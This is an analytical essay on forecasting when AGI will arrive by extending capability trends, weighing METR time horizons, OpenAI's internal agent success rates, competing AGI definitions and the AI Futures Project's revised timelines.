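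Bender distinguishes three meanings of "generalisation": a system works on data it was not developed with; one type of algorithm suits many tasks, though each trained system still does only one; or an algorithm learns as flexibly as people do. In her view, researchers have often treated a huge dataset or a varied set of tests as evidence of generalisation in the third sense without justification. Mitchell makes a similar complaint about the names of benchmarks. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark by exploiting statistical shortcuts, which leads to headlines claiming that computers read better than people.

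This objection is strong against forecasts that treat progress in driving, protein folding and chatbots as one trend. It is weaker against forecasts based on language models alone, because a single current model can write software, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games. We can test how many tasks that model does and how well it does new ones, whatever we call it.

In a 2021 paper, Gebru, Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify the conditions it should work under. They favour systems with a defined purpose.

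The testing argument is still a good reason to be careful with claims of generality, but it does not show that generality is impossible, since people's abilities are equally hard to specify in full. The "stochastic parrots" argument is about whether models understand meaning, which is partly a philosophical question, and a forecaster only needs to know what work they can do. Models have produced computer-checked proofs of open problems, so even if they only produce likely sequences of words, that can be enough for very difficult work.

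### How the general side replies

Proponents of the general view can point out that models have passed many of the limits that sceptics predicted. Chollet expected slower progress on his own test, the compounding errors that LeCun predicted did not stop models from completing long tasks, and Apple's puzzles look easy for a model that can write a program. This is good evidence against claims that a particular task is out of reach for years, but weaker evidence for transfer, because developers may have passed each limit by training for it.

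They can also argue that transfer may not matter. Suppose, for illustration, that intellectual work consists of 20,000 kinds of task and that preparing training for each costs $500,000, for a total of $10 billion. That is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A model trained this way could do most paid intellectual work while being narrow by Chollet's definition. The plan depends on finding a way to score all 20,000 tasks, and the model would fall behind as jobs changed unless developers kept adding training. If the plan worked, AGI, in the sense of AI that does the work, could still arrive soon even though the narrow view was correct.

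### What would count against the narrow view

Sceptics can make testable predictions by naming tasks in advance, rather than calling each new success narrow after the fact. At the end of 2024 Marcus bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. In September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them. One of the tasks is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check, and the Riemann proof suggests that AI is now at least close to doing this.

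Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by appealing to these tasks. Marcus chose them long before Astra, so they were not a response to it. But Forrester is right that several look more like tests of superintelligence. Failing to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, for example, would not show that a model is narrow, since nearly everyone would fail.

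The next version of ARC-AGI could provide a fairer test. Leading models have initially scored close to zero on each version so far, and scores have risen only after developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect. If GPT-6.2 or a similar model did well on a new kind of task on its first attempt, that would be strong evidence against both Chollet's version of the narrow view and the coverage argument. Another initial failure followed by rapid improvement would support them.

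This would be fair, though, only if the designers chose the tasks without first checking which ones models fail. Otherwise, low initial scores would partly reflect how the tasks were picked. The designers could draw at random from a large collection of tasks, each of which ordinary people can learn in an hour, and publish every result. They could also let the model practise each task for as long as a person does, then compare how much each improved.

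## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work

A new set of puzzles could show how well models learn unfamiliar tasks, but a machine would still score every attempt, and most paid work has no automatic scorer. If the general view is right, models should be improving at open-ended tasks about as fast as at checkable ones, even if they started out worse at the open-ended ones, whereas on the narrow view they should be improving at open-ended tasks much more slowly.

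### Where the line falls

Whether a task is checkable depends on how people find out if the work succeeded, and has little to do with how hard the work is. A computer can check every step of the Riemann proof, which mathematicians had failed to find for over 160 years. No program can score a mathematician's choice of what to work on next. It may take decades to learn whether the choice was good, and colleagues may still disagree then. Even checking the proof takes some human judgment, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

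Many tasks are partly checkable. Tests can show that code gives the right output in the cases they cover. A maintainer, the person responsible for a software project, also wants to know whether other people can read the code, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether it will cause trouble in a year. A maintainer can therefore reject code that passes the tests.

Open-ended tasks also tend to be messy. The instructions leave things out, conditions change halfway through, and the worker needs to know things that nobody wrote down. A model may fail such a task because it lacked information that any colleague would have had, rather than because it judged poorly. Missing information is probably easier to fix than poor judgment, but few studies separate the two causes of failure.

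Developers can also make some open-ended tasks checkable. For example, they can write a detailed marking scheme for business plans and train a second model to apply it. The results depend on how well the scheme captures quality and how good models are as judges.

### METR's tests of messy work and judgment

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues measured how messiness affected AI performance on METR's own tasks. They gave each of the longer tasks one point for each of 16 possible signs of messiness, such as the agent being able to make a mistake it could not undo, or having to seek out information the instructions did not give. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. But models had improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks.

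This is some of the best evidence for the general view, though it covers only mildly messy tasks. The average task scored about 3 for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR then compared automatic scoring with a full review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and reported the results in August 2025. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing code was good enough to add to the project without changes. It usually lacked proper tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix each piece, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task, so the model still saved most of the work on the tasks it passed.

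The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That weakness also matters for training, because a developer who wants a model to grade open-ended work needs one that can tell good arguments from bad.

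Models have improved at designing tests. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below" it. The bar was presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff. We can't turn these grades into a doubling time, so we can't tell whether this improvement is larger or smaller than the one on checkable tasks, where the time horizon grew about tenfold a year at METR's newest rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

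The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have written about a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR's results support the claim that the gap exists, but they don't show whether it is growing.

### Epoch's own work and a test of easy questions

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

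That 17-point difference is a problem for premise 3, because two models with nearly the same index score performed very differently on work the index is supposed to help predict. Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one employer, so the difference may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The average score was 82% but no report passed, so how good the reports look also depends heavily on which measure people use. Reports that all have to be sent back for corrections might still save an employer a lot of time, but they don't yet help one who wants to stop reading them.

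In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A program that checks only final answers would not detect many of these weaknesses. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If developers used such models to grade open-ended tasks, training would reward work that resembles what models already produce. But two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

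*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Its designers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

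These questions have definite answers, so the exam measures reliability rather than judgment. But reliability matters more in open-ended work, where there is often no test to catch errors and they can build up, as LeCun described. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls to about half after 23 steps. The exam probably understates models' usual reliability, since its questions come from known failures.

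### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

The largest body of evidence on real work comes from AI companies. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation.

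OpenAI had an AI classifier review the agents' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, carried the figures forward. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

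| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates would be much higher if they included tasks completed with human help. If more than half of successes in the longer band still involved an intervention in October, agents and people together completed over 70% of those tasks. A single short correction can count as an intervention, so a task that fails this measure may still have taken very little human time.

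Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as a stumble on core software engineering. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the narrow view, because code is the standard example of checkable work, while watching a training run for signs of trouble seems to require more judgment. The coding tasks may have been longer or more complicated, but whether a machine can score the work doesn't explain all of the variation.

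OpenAI's sample is also less open-ended than research as a whole. The September analysis covered only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, which probably left out many where success was a matter of opinion. Researchers choose what to delegate, and are unlikely to hand over work they expect an agent to do badly. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. Plans are short, so this alone doesn't show that agents are bad at planning, but OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

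Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects this division of labour to last. He thinks people can hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and will do the work between tasks themselves, which is essential but hard to formalise. The share of Anthropic's research and development work at the highest level of its automation scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still 0%. Narayanan argues that even 100% would not bring a sudden change, because someone would still have to decide what the tasks are. He offers software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers.

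If Narayanan is right, the length of tasks AI can complete could rise indefinitely without AI reaching AGI. His argument depends on AI remaining unable to do the work between tasks. His group found that agents doing open-ended research lacked sufficient creativity and judgment, but he accepts that they might soon overcome this.

### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the company data to argue that time-horizon charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. Nathan Witkin had already argued in Transformer that METR's benchmark was not designed well enough for the role it had taken on, but he had no internal company figures. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the same model's time horizon is 33 times as long on benchmarks as at work for OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google. He takes Google's internal figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Using his 26.7-hour horizon for the best models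 of 1 September raises the ratios to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google.

The larger ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the OpenAI model that Naam matched has a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours, a quarter of the frontier's 26.7 hours. The ratio of 133 then includes both the gap between benchmarks and real work and the gap between that model and the best one, so the ratio of 33 is the better guide to how far benchmark gains carry over.

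In an addendum, Naam answers several objections, including that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure. Any error in converting index scores into time horizons would directly affect his ratios. In his October review of forecasts, Todd thought a horizon of six hours at 80% success was about right for the end of 2026, which is less than a quarter of Naam's reconstruction. A six-hour horizon would put the frontier at 30 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133. If the conversion overstates every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio for matched models falls from 33 to about 7.

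Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's and redacted much of what METR found at Anthropic. Fable's lead over Astra in Epoch's trial suggests that Anthropic's models may be better at real work. But a 33-fold gap is five doublings, so Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months at METR's newest pace to close it. Fable also did not meet Epoch's standard on any task, and neither did Astra.

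The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious, because it affects the 80% figure so much. METR checks that people can do its tasks, but researchers at a company will sometimes ask for things that can't work, or drop a project halfway through. If 15% of internal tasks of every length are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On the curve METR fitted to GPT-5, that makes the 80% horizon about five and a half times shorter. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%. OpenAI excludes uncertain outcomes, which may remove some of these tasks, but probably not all.

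METR and OpenAI may also be measuring human time differently. METR's times are for people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers did on METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of its own researchers would need, this difference alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. The statistical reanalysis of METR's data described earlier suggests another large correction, since it found that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long for a real batch of tasks. These corrections may overlap, so multiplying them all could overcorrect.

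It is therefore hard to say how much of Naam's gap reflects weaker performance at real work. Some of it surely does, because OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

### A gap in level or a gap in growth

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would delay a forecast without changing the argument behind it. If real work always lags by a factor of 33, AI can do real tasks of a given length 18 months later than benchmark tasks of that length if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and just under three years later if it is seven months. Most objections to Naam's figures concern this kind of gap. For example, if OpenAI counts an insider's time and METR counts an outsider's, the ratio is off by the same factor every year, but the growth rates are still correct.

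A widening gap is much worse for the trend argument because the delay keeps growing. Naam found slow growth inside OpenAI from June to October, at 80% success, which suggests that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's success rates give a more mixed picture. In March, its agents had a 23% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. In October, they had a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. So the length of task they could do at around those success rates more than doubled in seven months. At METR's newest doubling time, it would have grown by a factor of 3.8.

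We can get a rough idea of other success rates by drawing METR's curve through each month's two figures, with the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale) as the task length:

| Success without intervention | Task length, March | Task length, October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6 times | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | 5 months |
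| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

Performance on real work has kept pace with METR's benchmark trend at 35% success, improved somewhat more slowly at 50%, and hardly improved at 80%. Naam's conclusion therefore applies to reliable performance, and the same company's data could support nearly the opposite conclusion at a lower success rate. The last row is the least certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two bands, but its figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio.

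On METR's own tasks, the horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates, so the difference between the rows needs an explanation. Agents may have learned to do some long tasks while still making careless mistakes on short ones, which would fit the inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. Impossible tasks could also produce this pattern, because they limit the success rate no matter how good the models are. OpenAI says its researchers have been giving agents more high-level and longer work, so the tasks in each band may also have been harder in October than in March. If so, the table understates growth at every success rate.

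The evidence shows that AI systems do clearly worse on open-ended work than on checkable tasks. At moderate success rates, Kwa and colleagues' comparison of messier and tidier tasks and OpenAI's figures both suggest that progress on the two has been roughly parallel. The evidence suggests the gap is widening for work that has to be right most of the time without help, though this rests on a few months of data from one company. No one yet has a growth rate for work that nobody can score, such as choosing a research question.

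The forecast therefore depends heavily on the reliability the forecaster requires. Going from 2.2 hours to a month of work (167 hours) at 50% success takes 6.2 doublings, or 2.6 years at the table's five-month rate. Going from 12 minutes to a month at 80% success takes 9.7 doublings, which is a little under three years at METR's newest pace but about 15 years if each doubling takes 19 months.

OpenAI could help settle this by continuing to publish its success rates, ideally with a fixed sample of tasks and shorter bands. If the table's rates continue, by April 2027 OpenAI's agents will complete half of five-hour tasks without help, but will reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

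## What level of capability would count as AGI

Even if growth continues and gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work, a forecaster has to decide how far the trend line must rise to reach AGI. Premise 4 is that a known level of the measure amounts to AGI. Supporting this premise requires a testable definition of AGI and evidence that the definition corresponds to some level of the measure.

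### What the main definitions require

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades a system against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks that means, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since people are also better at some tasks than others. As of September 2023, they rated the leading models "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI, and cited mathematics as one weakness.

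A newer DeepMind framework starts from mental faculties instead of tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system below the human median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness. They don't think existing benchmarks can produce a reliable profile of a system's faculties yet, partly because there are too few good tests of learning and social cognition.

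*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It scores models on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, taken from a psychological theory based on more than a century of human test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Mathematics rose from 4 points out of 10 to 10, and reasoning about new problems from 0 to 7, but long-term memory storage stayed at 0. In August 2026 the project page still listed only those two models. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, an advantage of this approach is that the theory predates the argument about AI, though the designers chose the weights and the pass mark themselves.

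Other definitions are economic. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this at their Virtuoso level, and object that some parts of intelligence have no clear price and that a capable system may go unused for legal or social reasons. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

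The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts narrower milestones, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines. A leading AI company that had an *Automated Coder* would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can do all AI research and development, including choosing experiments as well as the best human researcher. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

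### A system that proves theorems but cannot learn a job

A system might prove famous theorems but be unable to learn a new job over several months. It would do the first day's work well from written instructions, but half a year of corrections would not improve its work. Current AI is not far from this. Levent Alpöge produced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, but current models may still lack continual learning.

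| Standard | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | Probably not |
| Burnell and colleagues' human median on all ten faculties | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 100% | No, it gets 90% at most |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on how much work needs long learning |
| Automated Coder | Possibly |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Possibly |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No |

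Chen and his colleagues argue that AGI is already here. They require breadth and depth but not fast learning, so they could accept this system as AGI. Chollet would reject it because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

The theorems don't count toward the score from Hendrycks and colleagues, whose mathematics tests stop at calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the ten scores in a way that gives more weight to severe weaknesses. A simple method of this kind is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the total zero, so GPT-5, which has a zero among its scores, would get 0% instead of 57%.

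The verdict under *Levels of AGI* is only "probably not" because Morris and colleagues call learning new skills a prerequisite but elsewhere leave open whether any particular task should be required. They also don't say how long the learning should last, so GPT-6 Astra's quick learning of unfamiliar games might be enough.

Under the economic definition, whether a model counts as AGI depends partly on whether developers can work around the missing ability. They could train a model for each job in advance, or have it reread its notes every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argued in 2025 that rereading would fail on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. Part of that claim is now out of date because models have since finished week-long tasks, but many jobs take much longer than a week to learn.

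Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considers continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible limits of current methods, but he doubts that automating AI research requires either. A company could keep updating its model and training it on new tasks as they came up. So a system that most of these definitions exclude might still automate AI research, and perhaps then work out continual learning. For a forecaster worried about AI speeding up AI research, when such a system arrives may matter more than when AGI does.

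Small differences in wording can change forecasts a lot. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so we would expect the two dates to be fairly close. Sarma and colleagues say the second milestone requires deployment as well as capability, which may explain some of the 69-year difference. They also report that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

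### Why no point on the trend line is known to match

Forecasters have to guess what time horizon or index score would count as AGI, because there is no agreed example of AGI to measure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this objection in its online supplement, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* They accept that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two, but the line doesn't show what an AI at a given point on it will be able to do, which is what people usually want to know. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers could forecast a model's perplexity, but they had to build and test the model to find out how well it played chess. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, nobody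 knows at what point on the chart an AI becomes able to kill everyone.

Time horizons are easier to interpret than perplexity, because "software tasks that take a person a month" describes actual work. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. METR's tasks come with written instructions, and METR scores each one separately, so a horizon doesn't measure whether doing one job makes a model better at the next. A very long task might test this indirectly, since anyone who spends six months on a project has to use what they learned early on. A six-month horizon would be some evidence that a model can build up knowledge, at least in software, but recent models have reached only about a week.

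A single index score also doesn't show which tasks a system does well. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly the same score but performed very differently on Epoch's own work. Two systems with the same score could therefore fall on opposite sides of a definition of AGI. This uncertainty isn't a reason to expect AGI later, though, because the level required could be either lower or higher than forecasters assume.

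### How much the choice of target matters

The AI Futures Project used to date the Automated Coder by choosing a time horizon and extending METR's trend to it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. The date formula gives the extra wait for each target, compared with one month:

| Required horizon | Extra doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each | At 19 months each |
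|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6 | 14 months | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 years | 5.2 | 21 months | 3.0 years | 8.2 years |
| 100 years | 10.2 | 3.4 years | 6.0 years | 16 years |

Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time in April 2026 was four months. METR's original figure is seven months, and the rough estimate from OpenAI's internal work is 19 months at 80% success.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, which is about six months at his doubling time but two and a half years at the slowest rate in the table. The size of the cut matters less than his reliance on an impression of one model, which he used because there was no measured link between horizons and replacing engineers.

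By August, the group had a more basic doubt about whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this unclear because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and its horizon will then be infinite. If a company still needs its engineers until then, reaching an Automated Coder would take infinitely many doublings, and a trend with a constant doubling time would give no date.

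A forecaster can still get a date by assuming that doublings become faster. If the first takes d months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, then:

**time for infinitely many doublings = d / (1 − q)**

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before (q = 0.9), the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If q is 0.98, this takes 200 months, or nearly 17 years. The first five doublings would take 16 months and 19 months respectively, a difference that would be hard to detect in METR's data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model for this sensitivity, since changing the setting that controls how quickly doublings get easier could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

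One reply is that some finite horizon must be enough. An AI that could reliably finish tasks that would take one person a thousand years could surely replace a company's programmers. A thousand years of work is about 2 million hours, or 15.6 doublings above a working week. Those doublings would take under five years at METR's newest doubling time and about nine at the old one. But this estimate gives only a latest date, and it holds only if the trend continues far beyond any task that METR could time people on.

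### Extrapolating speed-up or revenue instead

These problems led Lifland and colleagues to look for a quantity whose target would be easier to guess. They prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

**wait = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))**

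Kokotajlo's median guesses are a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which put the Automated Coder in May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

Today's uplift is much less certain. In surveys of Anthropic staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If uplift is 1.2 today, the wait is 33 months instead of 21. Using uplift instead of time horizons therefore makes the target less of a problem but the starting point harder to measure.

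The method also assumes that a large enough speed-up means AI can work without people. A reader of the August update objected that AI might still need them. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the company's engineers are 20 times as fast. But if the other 5% is essential, AI alone produces nothing usable, and the company would rather keep its engineers than its AI. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which is plausible but is part of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

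Revenue is easier to measure. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Lowering the target to $10 trillion brings the date forward by about 1.6 years. The group concedes that earlier fast-growing technology sectors all levelled off and that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that products without general intelligence, such as the iPhone, have also earned billions.

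The AI Futures Project's newer version relates revenue to capability instead of to the date. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, so the group extends that relationship to guess how much a leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. This lets the forecast allow for slower growth in computing power. But the method leaves out profit margins and how much computing power companies reserve for customers, both of which also affect revenue.

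The group estimated similar dates for the Automated Coder using time horizons, uplift and revenue, and finds the agreement somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent measurements, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all of them. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs for the full one. All three estimates are also for a coding milestone rather than AGI. The group's closest milestone to AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and estimating its date requires converting ability at AI research into ability at everything else, a step the group calls very rough.

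## How each side's premises set its dates

To predict when AGI will arrive by extending a trend line, a forecaster needs the current level of AI capability, its doubling time and the level that would count as AGI. People who disagree about the premises either put different numbers into the same formula or refuse to use it. A worked example shows roughly how many years each disagreement adds to or subtracts from the forecast.

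The target here is 80% success on tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. In April, Kokotajlo chose a one-year horizon as his requirement for an Automated Coder. Anyone who uses it to predict when AGI will arrive also has to assume that a model with that horizon could do most other intellectual work.

### One target, many dates

A forecaster who trusts benchmarks can start from Naam's benchmark-derived horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The target is 75 times as long, or 6.2 doublings away. Reaching it takes about 22 months at METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months, and 44 months at the older doubling time of seven months. A forecaster who thinks only real work counts can start from 12 minutes, roughly OpenAI's internal figure in Naam's comparison. The target is then 10,000 times as long, or 13.3 doublings away, which takes about 4 years at the faster rate and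 7.8 years at the slower one.

Research feedback shortens the later doublings. If the first takes d months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, then:

**time for n doublings = d × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)**

With d at 3.6 and q at 0.9, the wait falls from 22 months to 17 when starting from 26.7 hours, and from 48 months to 27 when starting from 12 minutes. The second wait shrinks much more because it includes more of the late doublings, which feedback shortens most. A forecaster who expects strong feedback therefore has less reason to worry about the gap between benchmarks and real work.

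A ceiling works differently. On the S-curve used earlier, a ceiling of K hours delays a target of T hours by this much:

**extra doublings = log2(K / (K − T))**

A ceiling of 10,000 hours delays the date by a third of a doubling time, or about five weeks at the fast rate. A ceiling of 4,000 hours delays it by one doubling time, and a ceiling of 2,200 by three and a half. At 2,000 hours or below, AI never reaches the target. Most possible ceilings either hardly change the date or prevent AI from reaching the target at all, so a forecaster mainly needs to judge how likely growth is to stop short of it.

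| How the horizon grows | Date, starting from 26.7 hours | Date, starting from 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | July 2028 | August 2030 |
| Doubles every 7 months | April 2030 | mid-2034 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less than the last | February 2028 | December 2028 |
| First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 10% less than the last | June 2029 | January 2031 |
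| Doubles every 3.6 months at first, with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | November 2028 | December 2030 |
| Has a ceiling of 2,000 hours or less | never | never |

The strong narrow view has no row in the table because it gives no date. On that view, models could reach 2,000 hours on the kinds of task developers train them for and still be far from AGI. The date would depend on when somebody finds the missing idea, which could be next year or next century, and there is no trend line for that.

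Someone with a milder version of the narrow view can still use the formula, but with a slower rate. The rough estimate from OpenAI's internal work at 80% success was one doubling every 19 months. From a starting point of 12 minutes, that rate puts the target 21 years away, in September 2047. The choice of starting point and doubling time therefore moves the date by 19 years, even if no one assumes a ceiling or disputes any benchmark score.

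### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project accepts most of the trend argument and adds research feedback to it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year when a forecaster gives some weight to much later dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

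| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The last row is a harder milestone than the others. In August, Lifland expected AI that could replace a company's programmers to arrive in January 2030. Less than three months later, he expected AI that could also replace its researchers to arrive at least two years sooner than that.

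Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest reason for their update was METR's assessment of Anthropic and the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that they derive from it. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

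They tried several methods of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the rate at which each index point adds more speed-up | July or December 2027 |
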